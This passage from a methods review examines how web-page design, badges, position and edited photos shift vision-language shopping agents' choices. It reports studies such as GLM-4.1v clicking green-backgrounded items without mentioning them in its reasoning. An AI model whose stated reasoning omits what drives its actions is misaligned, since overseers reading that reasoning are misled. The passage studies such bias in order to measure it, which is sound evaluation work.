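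A tester could also apply the method to parts of an image by removing the target object or the gripper from every camera view during one phase and running the task to the end. This would combine the regions in *VLA-Trace* with the timing in *IMPACT-VLA*. Five objects in five phases already make 25 blocks, or 3,328 runs per task with 128 random orders, and each run would need a convincing edit of every frame in the chosen phase. In a simulator, the tester can avoid the image editor by rendering the frames without the object but keeping it in the physics simulation, so the robot can still touch it.

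## Changing the design of web pages shown to agents

A browser draws a web page from code, so an experimenter can change the code and have the browser redraw the page. This edits the state that produces the image, as in the Atari games, and the browser renders a green background or a larger heading as cleanly as the original. A styling language called CSS controls most of a page's appearance, so the experimenter can change how an item looks without changing its text.

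Even when an edited page renders cleanly, the edit can change more than the experimenter intended. Larger text wraps onto extra lines, which makes the item's card (the box with its picture, name and price) taller and pushes other items down the page, perhaps off the first screen. A dark background can make dark text hard to read. A card made 50% wider and 50% taller covers 2.25 times the area, so even an agent that clicked at random would hit it more often. Moving an item to a sidebar may make it look like an advertisement.

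These tests also require an agent that works from the screenshot. Many agents also receive a text list of the page's elements, and a new background colour may not appear in that list. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) describes tests in which the screenshot and the list disagreed. UGround and Aguvis, which click on screen coordinates, followed the list in 2% to 7% of cases. OS-Atlas, which acts by naming an element from the list, followed it in 96% to 97% of cases, so a purely visual edit might have no effect on that agent.

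### Restyling one item on a real page

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, saved pages from Amazon (laptops), eBay (headphones), Booking and Expedia (hotels) and NPR (news). They took the first item on each page as the target and made 48 variants of it that changed its background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, card size, sharpness, place in the list or position on the page.

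The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (UI-TARS, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1v) and OpenAI's Computer Use Agent (CUA). Each agent had to scroll through the page, choose the best item and click on it. The researchers ran each variant 50 times and recorded two measures. The target click rate is the share of trials in which the agent clicked inside the target's box. The target mention rate is the share in which the agent's written reasoning referred to the target, as judged by another language model.

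The table gives averages over the sites for some of the largest effects.

| Agent | Version of the target | Clicks | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | Original | 25.6% | 55.6% |
| UI-TARS | Text enlarged to 24 pixels | 40.9% | 58.0% |
| UI-TARS | Last in the list | 11.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Original | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | Card enlarged by half | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | Picture blurred by 1 pixel | 6.0% | 56.6% |
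| GLM-4.1v | Original | 28.0% | 41.4% |
| GLM-4.1v | Green background | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM-4.1v | Moved to the header | 14.0% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | Original | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI CUA | Orange background | 49.6% | 66.8% |
| OpenAI CUA | Whole card blurred by 4 pixels | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | Last in the list | 0.8% | 14.8% |

Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, card size, position and the sharpness of the whole card have strong effects, while typeface, text colour and the sharpness of the picture have minor ones. Because blurring the whole card did much more harm than blurring the picture, they infer that the agents rely heavily on the card's text.

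Their significance tests support only part of this. Six of the seven background colours, last place in the list and all three card blurs had p-values below 0.05. Enlarging the cards (0.119 and 0.080) and moving the target to the header, sidebar or banner (0.277 to 0.735) did not have significant effects. Yet all four agents clicked a target in the sidebar in at most 13% of trials. Some variants didn't work on every site, so there may have been too few comparisons to detect an effect. Text of 22 and 24 pixels did have a significant effect, although the researchers count font styling among the minor factors.

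The averages also hide large differences between agents. One shade of purple lowered GLM-4.1v's click rate from 28% to 6% but raised the CUA's from 36.4% to 44.5%. That shade isn't among the seven colours in the researchers' list, so the 11.7-point average probably excludes it. Blurring only the picture had little effect on most agents, but the slightest blur nearly eliminated Qwen3-VL's clicks.

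### When clicks and written reasoning diverge

With a green background, GLM-4.1v clicked the target far more often but mentioned it no more than before. If both rates cover the same trials, then in at least $77.0 - 39.8 = 37.2$% of them the model clicked the target although, according to the judge, its reasoning had not mentioned it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the effect of the colour. When the target was moved to the header, the model mentioned it in 92% of trials but clicked it in only 14%.

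However, the prompt required the agent to begin every piece of reasoning by listing all the items on the screen, so a mention of the target may be only part of this list rather than a stated reason.

The mention rate is more useful for separating items an agent overlooked from items it rejected. The CUA rarely mentioned the target when it was last or blurred, so it probably never scrolled that far or couldn't read the card. GLM-4.1v usually listed the item in the header and then chose something else. To find out whether the agents' stated reasons were accurate, the researchers would have had to count how often the reasoning cited colour, size or position.

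### Randomising a whole shop page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, varied every product on the page at once. Their mock shop shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions, randomly assigning tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and randomly changing prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each chose a product from a screenshot of the page.

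To separate the factors, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model. It gives each product $j$ a utility $U_j$, which is the sum of contributions from its position, tags, price and other features, and turns the utilities into choice probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp U_j}{\sum_k \exp U_k}$$

If a tag adds $\beta$ to a product's utility, the product's probability changes from $p$ to

$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

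For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" adds 1.06 to the log-odds that the model chooses a product. This raises the chance of selection from 10% to 24.3%, or from 50% to 74%. The table shows the effect on a product that starts at 10%, and the figures in its top row are calculated from the fitted coefficients.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
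| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The models also preferred different columns, with GPT-4.1 favouring the leftmost and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selection about fivefold, from 4.5%.

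Random assignment ensures that a badge or a good position doesn't go mainly to better products, so the differences are effects of the badge or position. These effects don't necessarily depend on how the page looks, since the models still responded to rank and badges when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a ranked text list. An "Overall Pick" badge also gives the agent information, so adding one isn't a semantics-preserving edit, and a preference for the badge may be reasonable. A preference for a good position could also be reasonable if an agent assumes that shops list the best products first, but telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

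These effects may not last beyond one version of a model. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

Choice rates also have a ceiling, so cues of very different strengths can produce nearly equal rates. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of text descriptions and raised the price of the product with a sales claim until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product in at least 95% of trials for each of six claims or framings, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

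An agent that always picks the first option will choose each product 50% of the time if the order is balanced, so it will appear indifferent between them. Buecheler and colleagues report that this bias became almost deterministic when they used images, and they couldn't measure how much an image cue was worth in terms of price.

### Changing the product photographs

A seller can also change the picture inside the card. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used a generative editor to restyle photographs of products, hotels and houses, as well as synthetic pictures of job candidates. They instructed the editor to keep the main subject the same. Nine vision-language models then chose between pairs of images. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and set aside choices that changed with the order.

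A simple request to make the picture more appealing added about 0.2 to 0.4 to its chance of being chosen. Repeated editing, in which a judge model compared versions and suggested improvements, often added another 0.1 to 0.3. These edits were designed to get the picture chosen, so an ordinary change of lighting or background may have a much smaller effect.

The edits also changed many things at once. They placed products in furnished rooms, dressed candidates in business clothes, and added plants and better furniture to hotels. Cherep and colleagues concede that some of these changes could make the option itself more attractive. People also responded to the edits. In a study with 154 participants, the estimated probability of choosing an image was about 0.3 for the originals and 0.56 to 0.62 after the simple edit.

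To test which changes mattered, the researchers summarised the successful edits as themes, such as warm lighting, and asked the editor to apply them directly. For hotels and houses, this brought the choices closer to those for the optimised images. For products, this approach did worse than the simple request. The themes still combine several changes, so the test doesn't separate the effects of lighting and new furniture.

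### Masking parts of the screen

No published study appears to have masked individual regions of a page to find which ones affect a web agent's choice. *Less is More* (2025) describes covering rectangles in screenshots, but only during training, to help an agent learn which elements matter.

In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), models had to locate a described element on a screen. Blurring the whole screenshot lowered accuracy by only 5.3 points, compared with 15.5 for removing it. The large effect of blurring a single card was found in a different task. An agent looking for the best item can choose another card when one is blurred, whereas blurring the whole screen makes every element harder to read.

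In the closest experiment with masks, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026, *Seeing Like a Shopper*) asked models to choose among letter-labelled products in photographs of shop shelves, then painted the products grey and left the labels visible. Qwen3.8-Flash still chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, compared with the 9.0% expected if it chose evenly. An occlusion map of this model's choices could therefore be misleading, because covering product A may have little effect if the model is responding to the letter.

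The researchers also rendered artificial shelves on which they varied products, letters and positions separately. Placing a product on the top shelf instead of the bottom one multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.9 to 3.3 for three recent commercial models, compared with about 1.1 for people. When the image was upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 preferred the physical bottom shelf, now at the top of the picture. This shows that position in the image causes these two models' preference, which fits the finding that web agents favour items near the top of a page. Preferences for letters and positions differed between shelves of blank packs and shelves of product photos, so what replaces the products affects the results here too.

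Position tests have another possible confound, because an agent may fail to see an item in its new position rather than see it and reject it. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) describes screen regions where models often fail to locate even a conspicuous target. Kim and colleagues checked for this by asking their models to find named products. The commercial models read the bottom shelf about as well as the top one, so their preference arose when they chose among the products. Web experiments could include the same check by telling the agent to click a named item in each position.

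### Average effects and single decisions

Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if the agent clicks the target when its design has changed and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y(0)$ be the same for the original design. A page experiment estimates the average effect

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(1) - Y(0)\right]$$

over many trials, whereas an attribution map compares the parts of one page for one decision. If a coloured background raises clicks by 10 points on average over five sites, it may do so by 10 points on each site, or by 50 points on one and not at all on the others. Neither case explains why the agent chose a particular hotel.

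The average also depends on the rest of the page. Yu and colleagues coloured one card and left its neighbours unchanged. If every seller used the same green, the card would no longer stand out, and its advantage might disappear.

A tester could build a map for a single page by removing each item in turn and running the agent again. Because these agents can click on different items when they see the same page twice, each version needs many runs. A page with eight products would need 450 runs, with 50 for the original and 50 for each edited version. At click rates of around 30%, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 9 points, so only large effects would be clear.

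Removing a card also moves the later items up. To prevent this, the tester has to put something in the card's place, but an empty box may affect the agent much as a grey patch does. A card marked "sold out" would keep the layout intact, and real shops display such cards.
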